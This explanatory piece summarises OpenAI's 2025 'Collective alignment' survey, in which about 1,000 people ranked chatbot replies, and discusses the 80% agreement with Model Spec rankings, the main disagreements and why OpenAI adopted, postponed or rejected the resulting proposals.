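OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec, which the participants had not been asked to read.

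The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is only an indirect measure of support for the rules. The Model Spec leaves room for interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences. If the figure refers to pairs of replies, random guessing would have scored 50%.

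OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, sometimes with a language model and sometimes with a researcher who read participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automatic method missed this, but it could handle many more responses.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the guidelines on political content were among those that changed. OpenAI was less willing to change the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules, which users and other companies can't override.

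OpenAI gave several reasons for overruling participants. They had judged replies one at a time, without considering what might happen if millions of people could get the same kind of reply. For example, a participant might reasonably approve a persuasive political message written for one person, while OpenAI has to consider that somebody could generate a different one for every voter in a country. Participants also weren't asked to weigh a more permissive rule on erotica against the safety of children. Some proposals also depended on whether the chatbot could reliably tell what a user intended.

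These are good reasons not to treat the survey as a binding vote. But participants might have reached similar conclusions if OpenAI had given them the same information and time to discuss it. The company says future surveys should allow more context and deliberation. It also admits that it didn't check with the participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.
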